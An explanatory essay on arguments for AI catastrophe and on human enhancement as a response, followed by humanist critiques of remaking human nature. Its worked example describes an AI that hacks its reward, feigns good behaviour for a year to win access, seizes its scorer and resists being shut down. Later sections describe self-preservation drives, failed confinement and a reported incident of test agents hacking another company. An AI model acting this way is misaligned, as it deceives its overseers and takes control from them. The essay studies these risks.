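People who want to merge with AI to survive assume that humans would lose a conflict with a separate superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. Altman expected the conflict because he thought AI would want to be dominant. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect disaster without assuming that AI would want to be dominant. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is their conclusion. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think that people who build superhuman AI would, by default, lose control of it.

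People who expect AI to end in catastrophe reason in three steps. First, training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend. Second, resources and self-preservation are useful for most goals. Third, people can no longer correct a system once it is more capable than they are.

### How an AI gets the wrong goal

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing goals into it. They start with an artificial neural network, which contains billions of adjustable numbers. They give it a task, score the result, and use a procedure that nudges each number in the direction that would have raised the score. After many rounds, the system does the task well. The engineers can inspect every number but mostly can't tell from them what the system is trying to achieve. Soares describes such systems as "grown not crafted" in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence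 Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025).

The score depends only on behaviour. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, they get the same score, and the system may end up with the wrong one.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with natural selection, which favoured ancestors who left more descendants. Those ancestors acquired a taste for sex and sweet food, which helped them survive and reproduce at the time, but their descendants invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. This is only one example, and nobody supervised natural selection or corrected its mistakes, as engineers can with AI. But it shows that a process can favour one thing for millions of years and produce minds that want something else.

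Even if engineers could give an AI any goal, they would still have to choose a good one. The survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) mentions that a machine trying to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains so that they want whatever is easiest to supply. Today's language models make this mistake look less likely, because they can explain why nobody would want that. But Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a system can understand human values without adopting them, just as people can understand values they don't share.

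### A worked example

Suppose a company trains an AI to repair software. An automatic scorer runs tests on each repair and awards a point for every test passed. The company wants working software, but the AI's goal is to earn points. While the AI is weak, it can earn points only by repairing the software, so it behaves just as it would if its goal were working software.

As the AI becomes more capable, it works out that the scorer is a program on a computer, and that whoever controls the computer can award any number of points. If the AI tries to seize the computer straight away, the engineers will probably notice, shut it down and train a replacement. Suppose control of the scorer is worth a million points and an immediate attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding. If the AI behaves well for a year, the company will give it enough access to raise that chance to 90%. Trying now is worth 0.05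 × 1,000,000 = 50,000 points on average, while waiting is worth 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000, plus whatever the AI earns honestly in the meantime. So it does excellent work for a year, and the engineers trust it more and more.

(The numbers are invented, but the AI will wait whenever waiting improves its chances enough.)

After the AI has taken the scorer, people could still take it back, so the AI will be safer if they can't. Computers break down, so the AI needs spare ones, and factories and power stations to keep them running. If more hardware always means a higher or better-protected score, the AI never has enough energy and land. People need both too, so the AI would compete with them even if it resented nobody and had no robot army.

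The same argument applies to goals other than points. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Bostrom argued that staying in operation, keeping its present goals and acquiring resources would help an AI achieve almost any goal. Bostrom also argued that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so a more intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily stop wanting points.

The example depends on the AI wanting as many points as it can get. An AI that wanted only a hundred points and had them would be less dangerous, though it might still use extra computers to raise its chance of keeping them from 99% to 99.9%. If it also cared about the damage it did along the way, the extra 0.9 percentage points wouldn't be worth it. But caring about damage is another goal that developers would have to train into the AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone knows how to do that reliably.

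### No second try

Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching them fail. Soares argues that we don't get retries with superintelligence. Engineers can safely test an AI that is too weak to overpower them, but they want to know how it will behave once it is strong enough to do so. In the example, a year of tests would have found nothing wrong.

An AI might not need to be much cleverer than people to reach that point. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that its owners, or the AI itself, can copy it cheaply, and that the copies may coordinate better than humans do. An AI that thinks just twice as fast as any person can beat people at any intellectual task with a time limit. Confining the AI would help for a while. Sotala and Yampolskiy think confinement is worth developing as a first line of defence, but they report a consensus that such external constraints are useless against a true superintelligence,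 as Vinge had also expected.

They also describe a slower route to catastrophe, with no sudden seizure of power. People hand over more and more decisions because AI decides better or more cheaply, until they depend on it too much to replace it, even if it has stopped obeying them.

All this makes catastrophe plausible, but Yudkowsky and Soares claim much more in the book's title. Someone who gives each of the three steps an 80% chance of being right, and treats them as independent, gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. At 50% each, the result is 12.5%. Kraus (2025) also regards the case as unsettled in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare. But even a 12.5% chance that everyone dies would justify drastic precautions, so Yudkowsky and Soares could have claimed much less and asked for nearly the same policies.

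Some allies of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wish it had taken a more moderate tone. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes these "incrementalists", who think moderation keeps academia, industry and government willing to listen. MIRI thinks the public is tired of hedged messages and might act on a blunt one. Alexander notes that each side sincerely believes its own message and also thinks it is better public relations.

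### Bostrom on implants and genes

The people who make this case disagree about brain enhancement. In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered several routes to superintelligence and judged brain–computer interfaces unlikely to lead there. One reader quotes his reasoning at length in the comments on *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

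Bostrom began with the medical risks of brain implants, which include infection, bleeding and cognitive decline. He cited a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than controls on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. A severely disabled patient might accept such risks, but a healthy person would want a very large benefit in return. Bostrom thought that benefit would be hard to provide, because healthy people can already get most of what an implant would offer, including internet access, by using their eyes and fingers.

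His main argument is that sending more data to the brain would, by itself, do little to make a person think or learn faster. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain, the visual cortex, specializes in extracting meaning from them. For extra data to help, engineers would also have to upgrade the neural machinery that makes sense of it. That machinery is almost all of the brain, so they would need a "whole brain prosthesis". A device that can do everything a brain does is already an artificial general intelligence, and it would work equally well outside a skull.

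Readers on LessWrong raised some good objections. One pointed out that the retina takes in millions of bits per second, but people can send out only a few bits. Musk complains about this same bottleneck, and Bostrom's figures for the retina don't address it. The reader imagined a chess player whose brain sends each candidate move to a computer and gets a verdict within milliseconds. This would be a real gain in speed, but the computer would do most of the analysis, and faster output alone wouldn't improve the player's own ideas.

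The same reader argued that for some time engineers will be able to reproduce only some parts of the brain, and that during this period a hybrid of brain and machine will outperform either one alone. That may be true, but he also expected the machine parts to eventually take over most of the thinking, so even on his view the hybrid is a stage on the way to AI. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?* accepts that machines could do most of the thinking and suggests that the connected brains could supply the values and goals. Whether the brains would keep that role is a separate question about control.

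Bostrom was much more hopeful about genetics. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarizes his view that genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. One method is iterated embryo selection. Scientists would select embryos, grow eggs and sperm from their cells, combine these into new embryos and select again, fitting many rounds of selection into one human generation. But he also thought smarter people would speed up work on AI and on whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. So enhancement might bring superintelligent machines sooner.

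### Why Yudkowsky came to favour enhancement

In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky argued that building a new mind is easier than upgrading an old one. He compared this to flight, where it was far easier to work out the principles of aerodynamics and build a Boeing 747 than it would have been to enlarge a living bird until it could carry passengers, while keeping it alive and healthy. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer with the analogy that someone who wants a sturdy house but knows no architecture may do better to copy an existing house than to design a new one.

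Capable AI has arrived and greatly enhanced people have not, which is the order Yudkowsky expected. But engineers grew AI systems that they don't understand, instead of working out the principles of intelligence as his analogy suggests they would. That is why he now expects the systems to kill us.

Even in 2008 Yudkowsky wasn't very confident in this view. He wrote that he might change jobs if somebody found an enhancement technique that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to reduce the risk. His opinion of the alternative changed later. Kraus recalls that on 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for MIRI called "death with dignity". The post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but in it he wrote that it was obvious by then that humanity wouldn't solve the alignment problem. If unaided people can't solve it, enhancing human intelligence becomes a more attractive option,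 however hard it is.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website. They want enhanced people to do alignment research, whereas Kennedy wanted them to compete with superintelligent AI. They regard the alignment problem as solvable in principle, but they think today's researchers can't tell a real solution from a theory that only feels like one. Alchemists could likewise be entirely convinced that they knew how to make gold, but they found out they were wrong without killing everybody. Researchers "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice their own rationalizations and reach the point where a plan they expect to work does work.

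Yudkowsky and Soares argue against asking an AI to do this research, because an AI that could solve a problem too hard for the best humans would already be clever enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. They argue that enhanced humans would come "pre-aligned", because they have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else.

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the same website for scientists and funders, lists two more benefits. Smarter people might write better treaties and laws, and if they also sped up science and medicine, there would be less reason to hurry towards superhuman AI. The page links to nine articles on particular methods. Seven are about genetic changes made before birth, one is about editing genes in the adult brain, and one, described as "speculations", is about brain–computer interfaces. The enhancement Yudkowsky favours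 is therefore mainly genetic, rather than brain implants such as Neuralink's.

In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who wrote several of those articles, says he wants many people to have cognitive abilities seven standard deviations above the mean. He believes this is the only way forward for humanity. On a normal distribution, about one person in a trillion is that far above the mean. Only about 120 billion people have ever lived, so there has probably never been such a person. No test can measure ability at that level, and nobody knows whether what tests do measure would still correlate with sound judgement there.

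*HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) argues that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce the risk from AI. It applies Bostrom's reversal test, which asks people who oppose raising a quantity whether they would like to lower it. Benson-Tilsen says that making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk. He argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help.

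One could reasonably answer yes, because if people were much less intelligent, they couldn't build superhuman AI and would face no risk from it. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a related concern, that people who are better at solving problems will also be better at developing dangerous technology. Benson-Tilsen's sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons why enhancement might increase the danger.

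Yudkowsky and Soares avoid much of this difficulty by insisting that governments shut down frontier AI development first, which would give the enhanced researchers years or decades to work. They say the plan won't save anyone if the next big breakthrough in AI comes in 2028 or 2032. They think it couldn't succeed alongside an AI race, because the researchers would have to finish before anyone willing to skip the safety work. They also call it very uncertain whether the plan would work, admit that they are not biotechnology experts, and want humanity to explore other options too. People who dislike enhancement can still join them in calling for the shutdown.

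Their weakest claim may be that enhanced humans pose no major alignment problem. They acknowledge that a small group of geniuses in charge of building superintelligence might seize power. They propose starting with people who are "visibly altruistic", enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed institution. But the AI in the worked example was visibly well behaved too. We understand human motives better than an AI's, so the cases aren't equal, but a person much cleverer than the selectors may be better at fooling them. The headline of Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes a different accusation, that of eugenics, which belongs with the moral case against redesigning human beings.

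### Enhancement among other proposals

Sotala and Yampolskiy compared enhancement with many other responses, including regulation, confinement and designs that give an AI the right motives. They listed merging with machines, which Musk also favours, among the most promising medium-term proposals. Of the enhancement methods, however, they preferred uploading a mind to a computer, because the biological part of a hybrid brain would limit its speed.

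One proposed use for uploading resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's plan. If uploading came before AGI, a team of researchers could upload themselves and run much faster than everyone else, giving them much more time to work on safety. The team would have tremendous power, so its members would have to be extremely trustworthy. The population of uploads might also change over time. The economist Robin Hanson expects employers to copy the uploads who work best and are willing to be copied, so that within a few rounds most uploads would hardly mind being copied or deleted.

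According to the survey, even Kurzweil wrote that connecting brains directly to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only another couple of decades. Only the electronic part would keep improving, until the hybrid differed very little from a pure AI. This weakens the case for merging as a lasting defence, though Kurzweil himself wants it for other reasons.

The survey and the 2025 book disagree most about stopping AI. Sotala worked at MIRI when he and Yampolskiy wrote that abandoning AGI was not a viable proposal, because no one had ever permanently given up such a general and useful technology. MIRI's president now says that everything else depends on an international ban. There is still no known precedent, but Soares and Yudkowsky have become more pessimistic about what happens without a ban.

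### What 2026 added

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had coordinated the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

This is uncomfortably close to the worked example. The agents apparently pursued a score, and they treated another company's computers as a means to it. Their behaviour can be explained without assuming any ill will toward Hugging Face. But the test had told them to hack, so they went beyond their assignment rather than inventing a wholly new one. People also discovered and contained the attack. The incident is good evidence that training can produce unintended behaviour and that confinement can fail,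 but it isn't evidence that people can no longer correct such systems.

In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slower pace in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Neither goes nearly as far as Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that OpenAI and Anthropic can't be allowed to exist. Also in September, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers warned in a paper that AI development could become too fast to control.

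Hinton and Bengio did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, so it would be foolish to dismiss their fear as science fiction. But they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who thinks the fear is badly mistaken.

### The doubts

In September 2026, LeCun repeated his view that large language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. The same month, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of exaggerated claims about AI, disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra amounts to AGI. If they are right, superintelligence may be further off than Amodei fears. But the argument for catastrophe applies to any sufficiently capable system trained in roughly this way, and LeCun is himself trying to build more intelligent machines by another method. Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded from the disagreement among experts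 that nobody should be very confident either that AGI is near or that it isn't.

Marcus has also argued that killing everyone would be difficult, because people are numerous, resourceful and spread across the planet. This is a fair reply to the book's title, but it is weaker against the risk of permanently losing control, which wouldn't require killing everyone. Despite his doubts, Marcus signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he wants strict regulation.

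Hanson has proposed that humans could live alongside much more capable AI if both sides respected the same laws. Old people keep their savings after they stop working, although the young could band together and take them. Humanity might retire in the same way, on a small share of a vastly richer world. Sotala and Yampolskiy respond by pointing to British horses, whose number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. After the combustion engine spread, it fell below two million by 1924 because the work horses could still do no longer paid for their feed. Unlike horses, people own property, but an AI much cleverer than its trading partners could legally talk them out of it.

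LeCun's most important objection is that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, as he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in a 2019 article for Scientific American. The Singularity Institute had dismissed the robot rebellion on similar grounds. The objection counters Altman's assumption, but it doesn't apply to the worked example, in which the AI had no wish to dominate anybody. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated the problem with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from doing that.

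LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. Designers would add objectives that forbid harm and correct their mistakes, as people have done with cars and aircraft. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about whether training can make such safeguards hold, and whether serious mistakes will show up while people can still fix them. A supporter of LeCun's view can point out that people caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face and could then improve the controls. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that those agents were still weak enough to be caught, and that fixing the failures people notice may not change the goals of a more careful system.

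## The humanist case against remaking human beings

Yudkowsky and Soares would alter human beings to save them. Humanist critics object to the alteration itself, and most would object even if it were safe and nobody had ever built an AI. Bostrom calls them "bioconservatives", though they include both secular and religious writers. Their best-known books and essays appeared between about 2001 and 2010, when genetic engineering was the technology in the news, so they mostly discuss parents who choose a child's genes. Only some of their arguments also apply to an adult who chooses a brain implant.

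### Equal rights and a shared nature

Bostrom's *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?* (2004) reports that the magazine Foreign Policy asked eight policy intellectuals which idea would most threaten humanity's welfare, and that the political scientist Francis Fukuyama chose transhumanism. In *Transhumanism* (2004), Fukuyama argued that equality might be the first thing it harms. The United States declared in 1776 that all men are created equal, but it left out women and black people. Slowly and painfully, advanced societies came to accept that a person needs only to be human to have equal rights. Fukuyama thinks this was possible because they believe in a human essence that outweighs differences in colour, beauty and intelligence. Transhumanists want to change that essence. If some people make themselves superior, he asks, what rights will they claim, and what rights will the people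 left behind still have?

Bostrom (2005) replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that "dignity" can mean either moral status, the right to basic respect, or excellence, which people have in very different amounts. He thinks enhanced people could have both without taking either from the rest of us. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and people who aren't white without reducing anyone else's.

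This history helps Bostrom less than he thinks, because those groups were weaker than the people who admitted them. Enhanced people would be stronger, so the question is whether they would still respect unenhanced people. Bostrom has a better argument when he points out that modern societies already live in peace despite very large differences in ability. Fukuyama could answer that they manage this because everyone in them is human.

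Fukuyama and Bostrom disagree about what gives people rights. If rights depend on meeting some minimum, such as being able to reason, unenhanced people will keep theirs even when others far exceed that minimum. But newborns and people with advanced dementia can't reason. Fukuyama bases rights on a shared human nature, which protects these people too without any test, while Bostrom sets such cases aside to be settled separately.

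*Antiqua et nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, teaches that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and not from skills or achievements. Leo XIV made much the same point in *Magnifica Humanitas*. On this view, no implant could raise one person's dignity or lower another's. That is a firm basis for equal rights, at least for people who believe it, but it also means that enhancement can't destroy human dignity and can only lead people to forget it.

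It isn't clear that a brain implant would change human nature. Bostrom observes that a hunter-gatherer might already consider us "posthuman" because we read, live in cities and know the age of the universe, yet we haven't lost our dignity. First Things' *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”* calls the comparison inapt because those ancestors were already fully human. That is a fair reply as far as genes are concerned. A hunter-gatherer's baby adopted today could grow up to be an engineer, which suggests that culture made most of the difference. But implants, like cities and books, aren't passed on genetically. The children of people who have them will be born without them, so if the human essence is what we inherit, implants don't change it.

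Fukuyama also argues that human traits are linked, so changing one will change others in ways nobody can foresee. He writes that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love, and that people without aggression couldn't defend themselves. He gives no evidence that love requires jealousy, but his general warning is sensible, and experiments can test it by checking whether a gain in one mental ability comes with a loss in another.

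Discover's *The Most Dangerous Idea in the World* accepts that enhancement threatens what we are and recommends it for that reason: "we must raze human nature itself". It argues that philosophy and religion have spent thousands of years making virtues of suffering and death because nobody could avoid them. Bostrom wouldn't go that far, since he expects enhanced people to keep and extend what is good in us. In a rejoinder to a later essay of Bostrom's on dignity, the political theorist Charles Rubin (2009) draws on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who was interested in the kind of dignity that inspires reverence. Rubin argues that increasing our power would be more likely to reduce this dignity. Power alone certainly doesn't make anyone dignified, but better memory or self-control might.

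### Designed children

In *The Future of Human Nature*, published in English in 2003, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried about children whose parents had chosen their genes. He allowed that all parents try to shape their children, but he thought a child could argue with an upbringing, reinterpret it and eventually reject it in a way that isn't possible with genes chosen before conception. Habermas feared that people who knew their genes had been chosen would no longer feel that they were the authors of their own lives. Their relationship with their designers would also be unequal, because the two could never change places.

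Bostrom replies that a person whose parents chose their genes has just as much choice in life as someone whose genes came by chance, and perhaps more, since health and talent create more options than they remove. If chance is the only alternative, he readily prefers parental choice. He also recalls that people in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage to children conceived by in vitro fertilization, and that this prediction was entirely false.

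The comparison with chance overlooks the parents' intentions. Traits that arise by chance are not part of anyone's plan, so the child has no such plan to live up to or resent. A woman whose parents selected her for musical talent may feel that she has disappointed them by becoming a dentist. The comparison with in vitro fertilization is better evidence, but the early parents who used it did not choose their children's traits. Habermas predicted how people would feel if their parents had selected their traits, and his prediction will stay untested until many such people have grown up.

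Habermas's argument applies to Wang's hope of augmenting his future children while their brains are still developing. It doesn't apply to an adult who asks for an implant, because that person is deciding about their own life. Habermas made an exception for preventing serious illness because parents can presume that the child would agree, but nobody can safely presume that a child would want a link to Meta's AI.

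### Sandel and the drive to mastery

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, thinks critics of enhancement usually give the wrong reasons. *The Case Against Perfection* (Sandel, 2004) rejects the argument from autonomy because nobody chooses their own genes anyway. It also rejects the argument from fairness because some athletes already have better genes than others, and nobody considers that cheating. If height enhancement led to an arms race, governments could subsidize it for the poor and tax buyers. Sandel supposes that an enhancement is safe and available to everyone, then asks what still seems wrong.

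Sandel objects to the "drive to mastery". He argues that people who want to control everything about themselves and their children lose the sense that their abilities are partly a gift. Raising children whose traits they didn't choose also teaches parents to be open to what they can't control, and Sandel thinks losing that openness would be bad even if designed children were perfectly happy.

Sandel also expects enhancement to weaken solidarity, and he uses insurance as an example. Suppose ten people in a hundred will fall ill, and each illness costs 1,000 dollars. If nobody knows who the ten are, all hundred can share the cost by paying 100 dollars each. If genetic tests identify the ten, the healthy ninety leave and the ten must pay 1,000 dollars each. Sandel thinks talent works in a similar way. He argues that successful people owe something to the less successful because they were lucky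 in their abilities, and that people who had designed those abilities would feel they owed nothing.

This argument works better against adults enhancing themselves than against parents designing children, which is what Sandel mostly discusses. A designed child gets her talents from her parents' choices instead of by chance, but she hasn't earned them any more than other children have, so she still has reason to share the rewards. Adults who buy an implant might well feel self-made, although they needed luck to be able to afford it.

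Sandel's most persuasive argument is about competition. He describes stimulants such as Ritalin, which students take to do better in exams, as "a bid for compliance" with a society that demands more and more. The same argument applies to Phoenix's prediction that people will get implants once a colleague has one. Phoenix treats the pressure to keep up as a reason to expect implants, while Sandel would treat it as a reason to change the workplace. *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), a review on the blog Crooked Timber, notes that Sandel doesn't say governments should ban enhancement.

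Sandel developed his argument as a member of the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. According to The New York Sun's *The Hubris of Genetic Enhancement*, the essay grew out of a paper he wrote for the council's project "Beyond Therapy", which produced a report of the same name in 2003. The council's chairman, Leon Kass, wanted people to respect the "special gift" of their own nature. Bostrom replies that nature's gifts include malaria and dementia, and that human nature includes a readiness to commit murder and genocide. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks things are good because they are natural, but Sandel doesn't think this. He believes that medicine honours nature by letting a child's capacities flourish, though he still needs a way to tell healing from improvement.

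### Eugenics

Sandel thinks the drive to design children brings parents close to eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity. Truthdig makes a similar accusation against Yudkowsky's circle, as do the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In a 2024 article in the journal First Monday, they grouped transhumanism with six related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They traced the movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that the race to build superhuman AI inherited eugenic ideals. Transhumanism has at least one real link to eugenics, because Julian Huxley, who proposed its name, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

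A movement's ancestry doesn't show that its present aims are wrong. The worst things eugenicists did were to sterilize and kill people, and Bostrom condemns state coercion and wants parents to decide. Sandel responds that two sperm banks were eugenic, even though neither forced anyone, because both treated children as products of deliberate design. One opened in 1980 to breed geniuses from the sperm of Nobel laureates. The other, a business with no such mission, looked for tall donors with brown eyes, blond hair and dimples because its customers wanted them. He may be right that such choices are troubling even without coercion, but they are much less troubling than what the word "eugenics" brings to mind. The accusation has more force if the choice is free only in name, for instance if parents believe that an unenhanced child will never find a job.

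### The reversal test

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that many objections to enhancement come from status quo bias, the psychologists' term for an irrational preference for whatever already exists. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey that asked electricity customers in California, some with a reliable supply and others with frequent cuts, to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with a reliable supply preferred what they had, as did 58% of those with frequent cuts. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other had.

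The reversal test, which Benson-Tilsen applied to intelligence, is a way to detect it. Suppose a safe and cheap memory implant would raise the share of last month's events that an average person can recall from 30% to 40%. (The numbers are invented.) A critic thinks this would do more harm than good, because grudges and embarrassments would last longer. The test then goes like this:

1. Ask the critic whether it would be good to lower recall from 30% to 20%.
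2. If the critic says yes, the position is consistent, and the test has found no bias.
3. If the critic says no, the critic believes that both more and less memory would be worse, so 30% must be about the best amount. Ask why.
4. If the critic has no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

Recall could take any value from 0% to 100%, but only a few of those values can be better than all the values near them. Bostrom and Ord therefore think the critic has to explain why our recall is at one of those few.

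They consider several explanations. Evolution might have set memory at the best level, but our ancestors had no exams or passwords, and evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, which isn't always what makes life go well. A change might also be disruptive, as when schools have to rewrite their lessons, but the disruption would be temporary and the benefit would last. It might bring unknown dangers, but also unknown benefits. Finally, a greatly altered person might not be the same person, though that is hard to believe if memory only rose from 30% to 40%.

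Bostrom and Ord think none of these explanations works for intelligence. The evolutionary one may work a little better for memory, because people still need to get over grudges.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test, in which a pollutant lowers everyone's recall from 30% to 20% and people get the implant to bring it back to 30%. Years later the pollutant disappears, so recall will rise to 40% unless somebody intervenes. Bostrom and Ord ask whether anyone would then poison the water to keep memory where it was. If not, 40% seems to be better than 30%, and the implant would have been worth having even without the pollutant.

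This argument is ingenious, but much of its force depends on the poison. In the original example, the enhancement is permanent, so people can lower their abilities again only by damaging their brains. An implant might be adjustable, in which case a critic could turn it down without doing anything repellent, and may have good reasons to.

The reversal test also concerns only consequences, so it doesn't address the objection that designing a person is wrong whatever follows. Bostrom and Ord concede that Sandel may pass it, because he thinks parents already control their children too much. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016), the philosopher Steve Clarke argues that critics can meet the test's demand for an explanation in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer cases than they thought. The political philosopher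 G. A. Cohen thought we have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even if we could replace it with a slightly better one, and this view might also meet the demand. Parents don't love a child because they think the child is the best available, and a humanist might care about human beings in the same way.

The reversal test's most important limit is in a footnote, where Bostrom and Ord say it is less conclusive for very large changes. A large change is more likely to overshoot the best value, since that value is more likely to lie between 30% and 100% than between 30% and 40%. A person can therefore consistently accept the modest implant and refuse Kennedy's "total and instant memory". The test is a good argument for trying small enhancements, but it offers little support for the Singularity.

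### Agar's reasons to stay human

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar takes roughly that position. He defended parents' right to choose genetic improvements in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004), a book that Sandel criticized. *La crítica de Nicholas Agar a los programas de mejora radical* (2016), a Spanish article, says his views soon changed significantly. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he argued against radical enhancement, by which he meant raising human abilities far beyond what people can now achieve. Penguin Random House's *Humanity's End* names his four main opponents, including Kurzweil and Bostrom.

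Agar argues that some experiences are valuable to one species and not to another. Suppose an enhanced woman thinks a thousand times faster than her husband. Talking with him might feel as slow to her as waiting for a letter, and novels about human love and failure might bore her. She may be very happy with what replaces them. But a person deciding today whether to be enhanced has good reason to value the marriage and the novels, and no reason to give them up for pleasures that mean nothing to human beings.

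Bostrom and Ord answer this by comparing enhancement to growing up. A seven-year-old can't see the point of most adult pleasures and will lose interest in many childish ones, but nobody concludes that children should stay seven. Agar could reply that adults who were once children can tell us the change is worth it, while no posthuman can. That is a reason for caution, but it would disappear once a few people had become posthuman. His argument is also weak against gradual change. If every generation changes only a little and values its own life, nobody ever faces the choice he describes.

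Agar also warns that radical enhancement could kill the person it was meant to improve. Kurzweil expects people eventually to move their minds onto computers, but the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer can run a program without understanding or experiencing anything. If Searle is right, someone who uploads dies and leaves behind a convincing imitation; otherwise, they get a faster and longer life. Agar expects medicine to have made biological life long and healthy by then, so people who refuse to upload would give up little, while those who accept might lose everything. The argument is reasonable about uploading, but it doesn't apply to adding electrodes to a living brain. It also fails if Musk is right about AI, because people who refuse might then lose everything too.

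49th Shelf's *Humanity's End* also lists the danger of a tyranny of posthumans over humans. In 2002, the legal scholar George Annas and two colleagues predicted that a new species would see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might attack first. They wanted to treat inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity. Bostrom replies that the tallest 90% of people could already gang up and enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. He expects a continuous range of abilities, with no clear border between two species.

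The comparison with height is weak because tall people aren't better at planning, persuading or changing the law. Bostrom partly recognizes this. He grants that someone might one day create a being able to take over the planet, and says its maker would have to ensure it had humane inclinations. This is the alignment problem again, applied to an enhanced person instead of an AI.

### The line between therapy and enhancement

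Almost all these critics accept medical treatment. Sandel welcomes it, Habermas allows it even before birth, and Agar also accepts moderate enhancement. Sigrid Schmitz, a gender studies scholar at the University of Cologne, is critical of transhumanism, but in *TechnoBrainBodies-in-Cultures* (2021) she says that brain–computer interfaces can and should help people who are paralysed or have had a stroke. She doesn't object to going beyond human nature. She asks whose brains will be improved and which abilities count as worth improving, and she suspects that the answers are those of successful white men who prize rationality over emotion. In her sample of research on brain interfaces, which she admits wasn't systematic, 3 of 32 first authors were women. This gives some indication of who does the research, but little of who will benefit from it.

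An essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, argues that transhumanists begin with a patient whom nobody could refuse to help, then argue that the same device would improve everyone else. One book it discusses is by Michael Chorost, who lost his hearing and got a cochlear implant, a device that turns sound into signals for the auditory nerve. Chorost calls himself a cyborg, but he was happy to hear nearly as well as other people and didn't complain that he couldn't hear what dogs and whales hear. The essay concludes that he was relying on a norm of health. If that norm can justify a treatment, it could also justify refusing whatever goes beyond it.

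The norm explains why helping Chorost is urgent, but it doesn't show that going further is wrong. A vaccine gives healthy people an immunity they never had, and hardly anyone considers that a violation of their nature. The norm is also hard to apply. Sandel describes two boys who are equally short, one because he lacks growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. Both would benefit from the same injections and face the same social consequences of being short, but only the first has a disease. A drug for the ordinary forgetfulness of people over fifty is just as hard to classify. The President's Council had doubts about enhancement, but it still concluded that distinguishing enhancement from therapy could not settle the moral questions.

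The distinction is more useful for weighing risks, since a paralysed patient has far more reason than a healthy person to accept brain surgery.

### One danger or two

Many humanists see little difference between a Singularity that goes well and a robot apocalypse. The New Atlantis's reply to Aaron Saenz, a writer for the website Singularity Hub, is a good example. Saenz doubted that anyone could guarantee friendly advanced AI, since nobody can control an intelligence that rewrites itself. But he was "not worried about a robot apocalypse" and thought films about killer robots only expressed the anxieties of their times. He believed people would be wise enough to walk away if machine intelligence threatened Armageddon, and would find a way to become part of it if it proved "all-consuming".

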